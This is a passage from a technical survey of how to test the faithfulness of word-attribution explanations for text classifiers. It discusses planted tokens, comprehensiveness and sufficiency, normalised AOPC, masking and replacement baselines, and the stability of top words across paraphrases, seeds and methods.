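Kamp and colleagues then turned to a task with real signals, detecting whether a text describes causes and effects. They joined three sentences on subjects such as climate change or traffic, either all causal or all non-causal, and included each set in all six possible orders. The sentence with the strongest signal therefore appears equally often at the beginning, in the middle and at the end. If the top-scoring token usually comes from the last sentence, position must be having an effect. Both models learned the task almost perfectly, with F1 scores above 0.98.

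For BERT, the top token came from the last sentence somewhat more often than chance, especially in non-causal texts, which have no causal expression to highlight. Different explanation methods mostly agreed on this preference, so it may come from the classifier. ModernBERT showed almost no preference on non-causal texts, with Bias-agg between 0.01 and 0.03. On causal texts, its values ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for the SHAP variant. Even 0.11 is a mild preference, since a split of 45%, 30% and 25% between the three positions would give about the same value.

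The top words varied more. LIME mostly picked causal verbs for BERT, such as "produce" and "increases". Integrated gradients on ModernBERT picked some causal verbs, but also punctuation, determiners and topic words such as "temperature". An explanation that scores "the" highest is implausible, but this experiment can't show that it is unfaithful because the correct attributions are unknown.

### Names, ratings and other imperfect signals

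A planted token differs from "superb" in ways that mostly make it easier to find. It does not occur in the original texts, but the added texts that contain it make up a sixth of the training data, a far larger share than would contain a word like "superb". Unlike "superb", which sometimes appears in bad reviews, it always indicates the correct label. It also has no synonyms that could make it redundant, as "excellent" can make "superb".

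Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a more natural planted signal. They replaced some of the actors' names in two-sentence excerpts from IMDB reviews, so that one actor appeared only in favourable reviews and another only in unfavourable ones, and trained GPT-2 on the excerpts. The two names appeared in just 0.3% of the training texts. Accuracy on favourable test reviews fell from 84.1% with the original names to 54.3% with the name of the actor from the unfavourable reviews. On unfavourable test reviews, it fell from 69.9% to 33.4% with the name of the actor from the favourable ones.

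The model therefore relied heavily on the names, but its predictions did not always follow them. When the names appeared in 1% of the training texts, they outweighed almost everything else. When they appeared in 0.1% of the texts and matched the label only 80% of the time, accuracy still fell by 4 points.

Those averages cover four training runs, each with a different pair of actors. Accuracy on unfavourable reviews with the "good" actor ranged from 15.7% to 55.9%. Classifiers trained with the same planting procedure can evidently rely on the planted token to very different degrees, which is another reason to be cautious about results from a single run.

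To compare methods, Eshuijs and colleagues inserted either the "bad" actor or a random name into the same favourable reviews and checked how well each method's scores distinguished the two. LIME and their own method, head-based token attribution, both did better than integrated gradients. Head-based token attribution finds the attention components that push the model towards a label and traces their output back to individual tokens. They designed it after studying how GPT-2 handles planted names, so the test favours it.

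On reviews without planted names, their method also gave the most concentrated scores, with an entropy of 3.47, against 4.51 for LIME and 5.26 for integrated gradients. For a review ending in "Rating: 4/10", their method ranked the token "10" highest, LIME ranked "vampire" highest, and integrated gradients ranked "annoy" highest. The rating is the most convincing answer to a human reader, but nobody planted it, so there is no known answer to check the three methods against.

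Ebert and colleagues tried the same procedure on planted tokens and natural ratings. They trained BERT on SST-2 with a planted token-in-context rule, took the test texts that the classifier had assigned to one class, and sorted them into three groups by their highest gradient norms. One group contained exactly the 227 planted texts. In the IMDB sample where they had found the reliance on ratings, 245 of the 2,500 reviews contained a rating. In the best group, whose top terms were digits, 98% of the reviews contained a rating, but the group included only half of the 245.

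A perfect result on planted tokens can be misleading. When Ebert and colleagues grouped the texts by the vector from which BERT makes its prediction, instead of by the gradient norms, they again separated the planted texts perfectly. But on the IMDB reviews, only 12% of the best group had ratings, compared with 10% of the whole sample.

Most of the rating reviews that the gradient norms missed had at most one digit among their five highest-scoring tokens. Ebert and colleagues conclude that natural patterns are subtler than planted ones and do not determine the label. The classifier may have relied on other words in those reviews, in which case the low scores for the digits were correct. Or it may have used the ratings without the gradient norms showing it. Editing the rating in each review and rerunning the classifier would help tell these cases apart.

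## Tests on ordinary text, where the important word is not known

Ordinary reviews contain no planted tokens, but researchers can still change the highlighted words and run the classifier again. If the scores are faithful, removing the highest-scoring words should lower the prediction a lot, and removing the other words should hardly affect it.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two measures turn this idea into numbers. Let f(x) be the probability that the classifier gives its predicted class for the text x, and let R be the set of highest-scoring words. Then

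comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction needed those words. Low sufficiency is also good, despite the name, because it means the words support the prediction by themselves.

For "superb" in "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", comprehensiveness is the same as the leave-one-out score, 0.612. When only "superb" is kept, the toy model's probability rises from 0.881 to 0.953, so sufficiency is −0.072. It is negative because "thin", which lowered the probability, is also removed. If a faulty method had picked "acting" instead, comprehensiveness would be 0 and sufficiency would be 0.381.

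Real classifiers also produce negative values. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) show a classifier that rates a film review as more positive when it receives only the words "the greatest family-oriented" than when it receives the full review.

The two measures can lead to different conclusions about a word's importance. If the toy model also gives "excellent" a weight of 3, both measures are 0.045 for "superb" in "a superb, excellent film". Keeping only "superb" gives nearly the same prediction, but removing it also changes the prediction very little.

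Like precision at k, both measures ignore how high the scores are. A good result is therefore evidence that the word matters, but not that it matters five times as much as the next one.

### When the shortened text is unlike any training text

Classifiers learn from complete sentences, so their response to a text with missing words may be weak evidence of how they process the original. In *Setting Optimal Reserve Prices Using Fine-Tuned Language Models*, for example, Foster and Ødegaard (2026) trained a model to read descriptions of used cars at auction and recommend a reserve price, the lowest bid that the seller has to accept. The model outputs a price instead of a class, but leave-one-out works the same way.

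For a "2001 Porsche 911 Turbo", the model recommended $18,149. Among the tokens in the listing's words, the zeros in "2001" had the largest negative scores. Deleting either zero raised the recommendation by $5,259, or 29%. Deleting either of the ones in "911" lowered it by $2,730. But deleting a zero changes the year to "201", and deleting a one changes the model name to "91". Deleting a zero therefore tests how the model prices a car from the year 201, which is a poor measure of how important the year is.

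The scores for all the tokens added up to $127,827, about seven times the recommended price, so Foster and Ødegaard treat the map as showing which tokens the price is sensitive to, not as a division of the price among the words. When they analyzed many listings, they deleted whole words instead of single tokens, which avoids the problem with the digits but still leaves gaps in the sentences.

### Deleting a word, masking it or replacing it

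Each way of removing "superb" measures something different. Suppose the toy model also has weights of 3 for "excellent", −3 for "dreadful", 0 for "average" and −1 for a mask placeholder.

| Change to "superb" | Logit | Probability | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | −1 | 0.269 | 0.612 |
| Mask it | −2 | 0.119 | 0.762 |
| Replace it with "average" | −1 | 0.269 | 0.612 |
| Replace it with "excellent" | 2 | 0.881 | 0 |
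| Replace it with "dreadful" | −4 | 0.018 | 0.863 |

Deletion and the neutral replacement agree here only because the toy model doesn't use grammar. The placeholder accounts for 0.150 of the fall after masking. Replacing the word with "excellent" tests whether the model's output depends on this particular word, while replacing it with "dreadful" tests how much the output changes when the opinion is reversed.

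How much the choice matters seems to vary. Delaunay's placeholder, which his models had not seen in training, lowered predictions about 50% more than deletion did, even when words were ranked at random. Kamp and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing words and masking them gave similar sufficiency scores for four small language models. They compared averages over whole datasets, so the two methods could still give different results for a particular review.

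The difference between a missing opinion and the opposite opinion is easiest to see in texts that people have rewritten. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing one aspect of each (food, service, ambiance or noise) so that it became positive, negative or unmentioned. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five other people rated each text from one to five stars.

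The paper illustrates its design with a four-star review, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Leaving out the mention of lobster lowers the rating to three stars, and calling the lobster terrible lowers it to two. Deletion would therefore have half the effect of reversal, even for a model that perfectly matched the human ratings.

Abraham and colleagues define the effect of an edit on a classifier N as N(edited review) − N(original review), where N gives a score for each class. They then tested how well concept-based explanation methods, including TCAV, could predict this effect without access to the edited review. Most did no better than a simple baseline that used the classifier's output for another real review with the desired combination of aspects. These results are from 2022, but the design still has an advantage over automatic deletion because the edited reviews are ordinary,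 readable texts.

Human editing is expensive, and the choice of replacement remains partly arbitrary. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a single replacement by averaging over every token that could fill the gap. If p is the prompt, r the model's response and p′ the prompt with token t in position i, the score is

Aᵢ = ln [ P(r | p) / Σₜ P(r | p′) · P(t | the rest of the prompt) ]

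The model itself supplies the probability of each replacement token. In the toy example, the likely words after "the acting is" might be "superb" (40%), "average" (40%) and "dreadful" (20%). The average probability of a positive classification is then 0.463, a fall of 0.417, and the score is ln(0.881/0.463) = 0.64.

This fall is smaller than the one after deletion because "superb" is among the likely words. If the rest of a review is so enthusiastic that "superb" is nearly certain, the score approaches zero even if the classifier responds strongly to the word. Shilpika and colleagues tested the method on text generation, with seven prompts and eight models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, so its usefulness for classification is still unknown.

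### Controlling how much of the text remains

Comparisons between scoring methods can also go wrong if the methods leave different amounts of text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. These versions remove words by setting their embeddings to zero. They use each word's score, scaled from 0 to 1, as the chance of keeping the word (for sufficiency) or removing it (for comprehensiveness), so the amount of text left depends on the average score.

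Huang and Chan measured this on IMDB reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the soft version of sufficiency, unlike the ordinary one, higher is better.

| Source of the scores | Expected number of words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM, their own gradient-based method | 62 | 0.138 |
| Plain gradients | 21 | 0.087 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
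| Value zeroing, which blanks out each token's internal vector | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores beat every method except the paper's own, even though they contain no information about the model. They kept four times as many words as integrated gradients did. The measure especially penalises concentrated scores, because a map with one dominant word keeps few others.

Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. For example, two maps of a four-word text might have scores of (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The first keeps 1.2 words on average and the second keeps 2.4. With π = 0.3, the first map needs no change. The second needs an α of about 2.7, which turns its scores into (0.75, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15), so it also keeps 1.2 words on average.

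The correction makes the comparison fairer but changes how concentrated the map is. In the second map, the top word's share rises from 37.5% to 62.5%. The corrected test can therefore show whether a method orders and spaces the words sensibly, but it can't confirm the top word's share in the original map.

Huang and Chan then varied π from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarised each method by the area under the resulting curve. They tested eight methods on Llama and Mistral models. On SST-2, all eight beat random scores on sufficiency with both models. On comprehensiveness, random scores beat seven of the eight methods with one model and all eight with the other.

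The methods thus did poorly on the kind of short sentiment sentence in which one word often gets most of the score. In the SST-2 curves for Llama, most methods were better than random on sufficiency when 50% to 65% of the text remained, and some were better on comprehensiveness when the expected share removed was 60% or more. Huang and Chan don't know whether the models need more context to do the task or whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Either way, a fall in the prediction after removing the top words means little unless it is compared with the fall after removing the same number of random words.

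They also give an example in which a single word is misleading, a long negative review containing the phrase "very little positive". Grad-ELLM highlights the whole phrase, while other methods tend to pick isolated words such as "positive", which on its own would support the wrong class. Removing only "positive" would leave "very little", and the effect on the classifier would be hard to interpret.

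### Why scores from different models are not comparable

Researchers often avoid choosing a fixed number of words to remove by removing all of them, one after another, and averaging the fall in the output. The result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For a text of N words,

AOPC = (1/N) Σᵢ [ f(x) − f(x without the first i words in the order) ]

Removing the highest-scoring words first gives comprehensiveness, and removing the lowest-scoring words first gives sufficiency. In the toy example, removing "superb" first lowers the probability by 0.612. Removing the seven neutral words next doesn't change this fall, and removing "thin" last reduces it to 0.381. The fall averages 0.586 in this order and −0.022 in the opposite order.

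Text length affects these numbers. If the text contained only "thin" and "superb", they would be 0.496 and 0.154, both clearly worse, although the attributions are correct in both cases. The neutral words improve the averages because each one adds a step that repeats the favourable result of the previous step.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that the classifier itself also affects the scores. They use four small models with four inputs, all equal to 1:

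- f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄
- f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄
- f₃ = 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄)
- f₄ = 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄)

Each model outputs 1 for this input. Removing the inputs of f₁ one at a time, from the most to the least important, lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. For f₂, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The table gives the best results that any order of removal can achieve.

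| Model | Highest comprehensiveness | Lowest sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| f₁, importance spread out | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| f₂, one dominant input | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| f₃, either input of a pair is enough | 0.60 | 0.325 |
| f₄, both inputs of a pair are necessary | 0.925 | 0.65 |

For f₁ and f₂, the true attributions are simply the weights, and they achieve these best results. The attributions for f₂ still score as more faithful, only because one input accounts for 70% of its total, compared with 40% for f₁. Explanations of a classifier with a dominant word therefore score higher even when both classifiers are explained perfectly. For f₃, where inputs can replace each other, no explanation can score above 0.60.

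Edin and colleagues correct for this by rescaling each result between the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal gives for the same model and text:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The correct attributions for f₁ and f₂ then both get 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency, as do those of the toy model.

They tested twelve classifiers based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, with eight attribution methods. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. If the lowest possible AOPC is 0 for both models, normalizing a raw score of 0.25 gives 0.83 for the first and 0.31 for the second.

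The next table gives the rank correlations between the rankings before and after normalisation, where 1 means that the order stayed the same.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI, pairs of sentences | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
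| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation mostly changes the order of the models and leaves the order of the methods within a model nearly intact. Edin and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent across all the datasets, but for sufficiency on SNLI the order of the models did not change at all. They list eleven published studies that compare AOPC across models and may need re-examining. The raw scores are usually good enough for comparing methods on a single model.

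Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of removal, and nine words can be removed in 362,880 orders. The researchers also use beam search, which builds up the orders one word at a time and keeps only the most promising few. Keeping five was enough for most datasets and took about a minute for a 100-token text with BERT. AG News needed 1,000, perhaps because some of its words have an effect only when removed together.

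A normalised score still depends on how the classifier responds to texts with words missing. The highest possible AOPC comes from a search for the order of removal that lowers the prediction fastest, and that order may work because the classifier behaves oddly on broken sentences. A low normalised score can therefore mean that the attributions are poor, or that the search found a sequence of strange texts that no faithful explanation would produce.

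### What sufficiency does and does not predict

Kamp and colleagues asked whether researchers can learn anything from sufficiency beyond which explanation of a given model is better. They used rationales, the words that human annotators had marked as the reason for a label, from six datasets covering sentiment, hate speech, arguments and other tasks. They fine-tuned BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo three times each. If a low sufficiency score means that a rationale is informative, models should recognise such rationales easily and benefit from learning about them.

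Neither expectation held up. Sufficiency did not correlate with how well a model could learn to pick out the rationale words. Training the classifiers to attend to those words helped in roughly half of the task versions. For BERT, the gain tended to be larger on datasets with low sufficiency scores, but the correlation of −0.49 is based on six data points and is not significant (p = 0.33). The other models showed weak correlations or none.

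For individual texts, high sufficiency scores tended to go with correct predictions, even though a high score should mean that the rationale is not enough. On the task where BERT benefited most from the rationales, the version trained with them was 62 percentage points more accurate on the tenth of texts with the highest scores than on the tenth with the lowest. The gap was 75 points for GPT-Neo, but only 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency measures how the rest of the text interacts with the rationale, and they propose calling it contextual impact.

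Part of this relation probably comes from the formula itself. Kamp and colleagues measure the probability of the correct label. If the classifier gives that label 0.9 for the full text, sufficiency can be as high as 0.9. If it gives the label 0.2, which means it gets the text wrong when there are two classes, sufficiency can only range from −0.8 to 0.2. The highest scores must therefore come mostly from texts that the classifier gets right, whatever the quality of the rationales.

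A sufficiency of −0.072 for "superb" therefore doesn't mean that the word is good evidence, that the prediction is correct, or that a classifier would improve if it gave the word more weight.

### A procedure for a suspected dominant word

No single test separates a classifier's reliance on a word from the side effects of editing the text, but several together can. The sequence below combines steps, some of them from published studies, as noted. No study cited here has validated the whole sequence.

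1. Measure the word's share of the absolute total and its gap to the second word, and note the method, the baseline and the output explained. The share comes from Bhatt and colleagues.
2. Delete the word, mask it, replace it with a neutral word and replace it with its opposite. Record the logit as well as the probability each time. Kamp and colleagues compare deletion with masking, and Abraham and colleagues have people write the neutral and opposite versions. Using all four on one word is a synthesis.
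3. Run the attribution method again on each edited text and see which word now comes first. This step is a synthesis. If "excellent" moves from a low score to a high one after "superb" has gone, the two words were probably redundant.
4. Repeat the edits with randomly chosen words and with words about as common as the suspected one. Huang and Chan supply the random comparison. Matching by frequency is a synthesis, meant to rule out the possibility that the classifier is reacting to the loss of any rare word.
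5. Remove groups of words with similar meanings, first without the suspected word and then with it. This applies the work on redundant words to ordinary synonyms, so it is also a synthesis.
6. Insert the word into neutral texts, and insert control words into the same places. Studies of essay scoring and of sparse autoencoder features have both used insertion.

The essay study shows why it is worth both removing and inserting words. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, tested three neural networks that grade school essays. They removed words in order of their integrated-gradients scores, starting with the lowest. When they removed a quarter of the words, a BERT-based grader kept at least 95% of its original agreement with human graders. With another network, deleting 40% of the words changed the grade by less than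 1%, while an earlier study that deleted about as many found a 20% fall.

These deletions suggest that much of an essay has no effect on the graders' predictions. Yet adding three words to a 350-word essay could change the predicted grade by 50 percentage points. The added words had unusually high attributions and often appeared with particular grades in the training data. The graders date from 2021, and newer ones may behave differently.

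In step 6, as with features for sentiment, the classifier should respond somewhat to an inserted "superb". A better test of reliance on the word itself uses texts where it expresses no opinion of the film, such as "The cinema is next to the Superb Hotel".

### Reading the score and the effect together

The procedure yields a score and an effect. The effect is the change after removing or replacing the word, compared with the change for control words. Both the score and the effect can be large or small, and the table lists the most likely explanations for each combination and what to check next.

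| Score | Effect | Likely explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Large | The classifier relies on the word in this text. | Decide whether it should, and try the word in texts where it expresses no opinion. |
| High | Small | Another word is redundant with it; the probability is saturated; the replacement has a similar meaning; or the method exaggerates the word's importance. | Remove similar words together, look at the logit and try another replacement. |
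| Low | Large | The method hides the word, or the edit produced a text that disturbs the classifier. | Compare several replacements and other attribution methods. |
| Low | Small | The classifier probably doesn't rely on the word, unless a redundant word conceals its role. | Remove it together with words of similar meaning. |

The result in the second row can occur even when the attribution is correct. Suppose a review contains "superb" with a weight of 4 and "excellent" with a weight of 2, and no other word affects the classification. "Superb" has 67% of the total score, but deleting it lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.881. Deleting both words lowers it to 0.5. The score for "superb" is still correct, because deleting that word alone lowers the logit from 6 to 2.

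Sometimes the scores are the more likely problem. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, studied three BERT-based models that detect dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. One, DAPF, fills in a masked diagnosis at the end of a prompt, and the other two use an ordinary classification layer. The researchers scored the words with integrated gradients, masked the 20% that most strongly supported a diagnosis of dementia, and measured how far the probability of dementia fell.

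| Model | Accuracy | Fall after masking 20% | Fall after masking 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPF | 0.829 | 0.006 | −0.032 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.808 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Ordinary classifier with the same prompt | 0.808 | 0.043 | 0.026 |

For DAPF, masking half the words raised the probability slightly. A reverse test, which restored masked words, separated the models more clearly. Faithful scores should give positive values in this test, but at 50% the result was −0.092 for DAPF and about 0.122 for each of the others. The third model received the same prompt as DAPF, so the prompt text alone can't explain the difference. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde suspect that the cause is the way DAPF makes its prediction, or an interaction among words that separate word scores can't express.

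Redundancy could explain small effects in the masking test, but it is a less natural explanation for the wrong sign in the reverse test. However, the evidence is weak because there were only 48 test transcripts and masking half of a transcript produces very unusual text.

### Excluding the top word from results for a whole dataset

A single word can also dominate a claim about a whole dataset. Suppose that removing the top word from each of 100 reviews lowers the prediction by 0.2 on average, but the drop is 0.6 in the 20 reviews that contain "superb" and 0.1 in the other 80. The average is correct, but it describes neither group, and leaving out the "superb" reviews halves it to 0.1.

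In the dementia study, the word "okay" may dominate in this way. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde averaged each word's scores across all its occurrences and kept the 163 words that passed a minimum frequency. For DAPF, "okay" had the strongest negative average, at −0.518, followed by "lid" at −0.140. "Okay" occurred only about a dozen times in the test set. The researchers got similar results with a lower frequency threshold, but that tests the effect of adding rare words, not of removing the most extreme one.

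The top word stands out even more clearly in Foster and Ødegaard's analysis of 512 car listings. They deleted one word at a time and reran the model after each deletion. They expressed each resulting change as a percentage of the listing's recommended price, then averaged the changes for each word, ignoring case. Before ranking the words, they excluded those from the listing template, the end-of-text marker, and any word that appeared in fewer than 20 listings, which left 971 words.

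"Reserve" came first, lowering the recommended price by 18.3% on average in the 106 listings that contained it. The next nine words, which included "1987", "blemishes" and "corrosion", lowered it by 3.4% to 6.9%. "911" raised the price most, by 7.6%. "Reserve" probably comes from the phrase "No Reserve", since the word appears in 21% of the sample and about 23% of the auctions had no reserve price. If so, it is the only one of these words that describes the terms of the sale rather than the car.

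Foster and Ødegaard do not recompute their result without "Reserve", but their published figures allow a rough check. The ten words that lower the price most lower it by an average of 5.9%. Without "Reserve", the average is 4.5%. The finding that signs of damage lower the recommended price still holds, but "Reserve" is the only evidence that a single word can lower it by nearly a fifth.

Dropping a row from a table is only the first half of the check, because the other words' scores still come from texts that contain "Reserve" and might change without it. A full check, which is again a synthesis, would remove or neutralise the whole phrase "No Reserve" in the 106 listings, rerun the model and the scoring method, and report the results before and after and the number of texts affected. It would then repeat this for a control word of similar frequency. If excluding the control word changes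 the result just as much, the result is fragile in general and does not depend on "Reserve" in particular.

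## Whether the top word stays on top when the text, the seed or the method changes

Deleting "superb" from a review tests one classifier on one text. A person who sees the word in deep red usually wants to draw a broader conclusion, such as that the classifier would still depend on it after a small edit or retraining. A different word may rank first when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning or the prediction, retrains the classifier with a different random seed, or scores the words with a different method. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the texts and the starting weights of new layers.

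### Measuring stability

Many studies compare two maps by Spearman's rank correlation. For a text of n words it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between word i's ranks in the two maps. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. Another common measure, the Jaccard overlap, takes the highest-scoring words from each map and divides the number of words on both lists by the number on at least one. Neither measure shows whether the top word has survived, as two changes to a map of nine words illustrate:

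| Change | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top three | Same top word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top two words swap places | 0.98 | 100% | No |
| The top word stays and the other eight reverse their order | −0.40 | 20% | Yes |

Rank correlation gives every word equal weight. When one word dominates, most of the others have nearly equal scores, so a little noise can reorder them and lower the correlation. Checking whether the same word still comes first is more direct. Reporting its share of the total as well distinguishes a word that narrowly loses first place from one that drops to zero.

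The best measure also depends on what changed. Rewording the text leaves the method and its scale the same, so the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the scores is informative, provided that each replaced word is matched with its replacement. With many seeds, one can report the share of models with the same top word. Different methods use different scales, so only ranks and lists of top words are comparable, and only if both methods give signed scores or both give unsigned ones.

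### Replacing words with synonyms

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, searched for word substitutions that change the map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. Each substitute had to be the same part of speech as the original word and, according to word embeddings, a near-synonym. They did not insert or delete words or replace very common ones, and they replaced at most 40% of a text. They tested gradients, integrated gradients and attention weights on five datasets and six kinds of network, including BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet.

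The search lowered the correlation between the original and altered maps far more than random synonyms did, for every dataset, model and method. For one news item, the correlation between the two integrated-gradients maps was −0.07, although the probability of the predicted class fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. For one film review, the correlation was 0.18. No network was clearly more robust than the others with the two gradient-based methods, but attention weights were more robust in transformers than in the older network.

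These are worst cases, because the search chose each substitution for its effect on the map. They show how much a map can change, but not how often ordinary rewording would change it. The substitutes also didn't always preserve the meaning. The similarity between the original and altered texts, measured with a sentence-embedding model, was above 0.7 in most cases, yet in the news item "Rumsfeld" became "Clinton".

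Ivankay and colleagues conclude that the explanations lack faithfulness. This assumes that if a classifier gives two texts the same class, it must have relied on the same words in both. Correct explanations of two such texts can have different top words. Suppose the toy model also has weights of 2 for "moving" and 1 for "fine". In "a superb, moving film", "superb" has 60% of the total score. Replacing "superb" with "fine" lowers the probability only from 0.993 to 0.953, but "moving" becomes the top word, with 67%.

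Myana and colleagues separate the two possibilities mathematically for their own gradient-based method. When the input changes slightly, part of the change in the map comes from the model's response, which a faithful method should reflect, and the rest comes from how the method weights the gradients. Raising the temperature lowers their upper limit on the second part and leaves the limit on the first unchanged. On image classifiers, their maps were on average about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method. However, very high temperatures spread the scores almost evenly, and a map that always gives every word the same score is perfectly stable but doesn't show which words mattered.

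There is less evidence for LLMs. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) added one token to the end of each of ten prompts and compared the lists of important tokens before and after. The overlap was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. If the lists were equally long, six to eight of every ten important tokens stayed on the list. Ten prompts is a very small sample, and newer models have replaced all three.

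In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased film reviews, but their stability score is the average similarity between the SHAP maps of different texts with the same label. It doesn't compare a review with its own paraphrase, so it can't show whether "superb" would remain the top word.

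### Retraining with another seed

A dominant word can be very stable across seeds when it alone decides the label. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 RoBERTa models, differing only in their seeds, on ten-word sentences that contained "John" in one class and "James" in the other. They selected 100 equally accurate models and scored the words by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the tokens. The correlation between each model's scores and the average of the other models' scores was close to 1, and only the name had a high score.

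Part of this stability comes from using correlation as the measure. Suppose that in two maps of the same ten words the name scores 1, the other words score 0, and every score has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 added to it. The expected correlation between the maps is about 0.97, even though the other nine words' scores in one map are unrelated to their scores in the other.

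When the researchers replaced "James" with random words, so that the label depended only on whether "John" appeared, the correlation for texts without "John" fell to around 0.7. They also found that stability differed between two real tasks, classifying scientific abstracts by field and classifying French press articles as news or opinion. They suspect this is because the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, though the texts also differ in length and language.

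Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, compared pairs of classifiers on four datasets, using four pretrained encoders from the BERT and RoBERTa families. The classifiers in each pair started from the same encoder but had different initial weights in the layers added on top. They made the same prediction for 88% to 98% of the test texts. On those texts, the researchers compared the two classifiers' top 25% of tokens. The overlap, averaged over the 16 combinations of dataset and encoder, was 68% for the gradient norm, 65% for KernelSHAP and 56% for integrated gradients.

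For comparison, two lists of five tokens that share four have an overlap of 67%, and two random lists would overlap by about 14%. The typical disagreement is moderate, but the lists for an individual text can differ much more. For example, both BERT classifiers gave a positive label to a sentence that calls a film "a deftly wrought suspense yarn" at heart, with subtler touches that add colour rather than substance. The top tokens for one classifier included "substance", "rather" and "coloring", while those for the other included "heart", "suspense" and the pieces of "deftly". Only "at" and "yarn" were on both lists.

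Complete overlap in the top five tokens doesn't guarantee the same top word either. In another sentence, the two classifiers shared all five, but if the published lists are in order of importance, as the description suggests, "fable" came first for one and "cultural" for the other.

In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) found that changing the seed of a French model that separates news from opinion could change its explanations even when its accuracy and prediction stayed the same. They argue that researchers should report the distribution of explanations over many seeds in such cases. A simpler classifier based on linguistic features was less accurate but gave identical explanations every time, because its training always reached the same solution.

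Some methods also involve random choices, and the resulting changes can look like effects of retraining. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) therefore varies the training seed and the explanation method's seed separately. If "superb" loses first place when someone reruns KernelSHAP on the same model, retraining didn't cause the change. In *More Than Words* (2021), Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues found that repeated SHAP runs agreed more when they scored whole sentences instead of tokens, but a sentence score can't identify a dominant word.

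### Maps that survive random weights

A weight-randomisation test, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2018, checks for the opposite problem, a map that stays the same when it should change. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) explains that researchers replace learned weights with random ones, often layer by layer, and compare the maps before and after. If the map barely changes, it can't show what the model learned in those layers. If a map still highlights "superb" when every weight is random, the highlight must come from the text or the method.

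Zafar and colleagues adapted the test to text by giving the layers above the encoder new random weights. They expected much less overlap with the trained classifier than between two trained ones, but found it only for KernelSHAP:

| Method | Overlap between two seeds | Overlap between trained and randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input | 67% | 64% |
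| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

The randomised classifiers kept their encoders, including any layers that training had adjusted, and they still separated favourable from unfavourable sentences in SST-2 quite well. Their accuracy was 0.21, 0.22, 0.30 and 0.80. The two classes are almost equally common, so guessing would give about 0.5, and swapping the two labels would raise an accuracy of 0.21 to 0.79. Three of the four classifiers had the labels backwards but could still tell the classes apart. Similar gradient norms may therefore be correct, although the results look damning for the gradient-based methods.

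The reversed labels may also explain part of KernelSHAP's low overlap. The comparison only includes texts where both classifiers predict the same class. If the labels are reversed, "superb" can support that class in the trained classifier and count against it in the randomised one. Signed SHAP values reflect this difference, but the norms used for the three gradient-based methods don't. The one SST-2 classifier whose labels weren't reversed had the highest SHAP overlap of the four, at 33% against 14% to 23%. That is still well below the 62% between seeds, so there must be other causes too.

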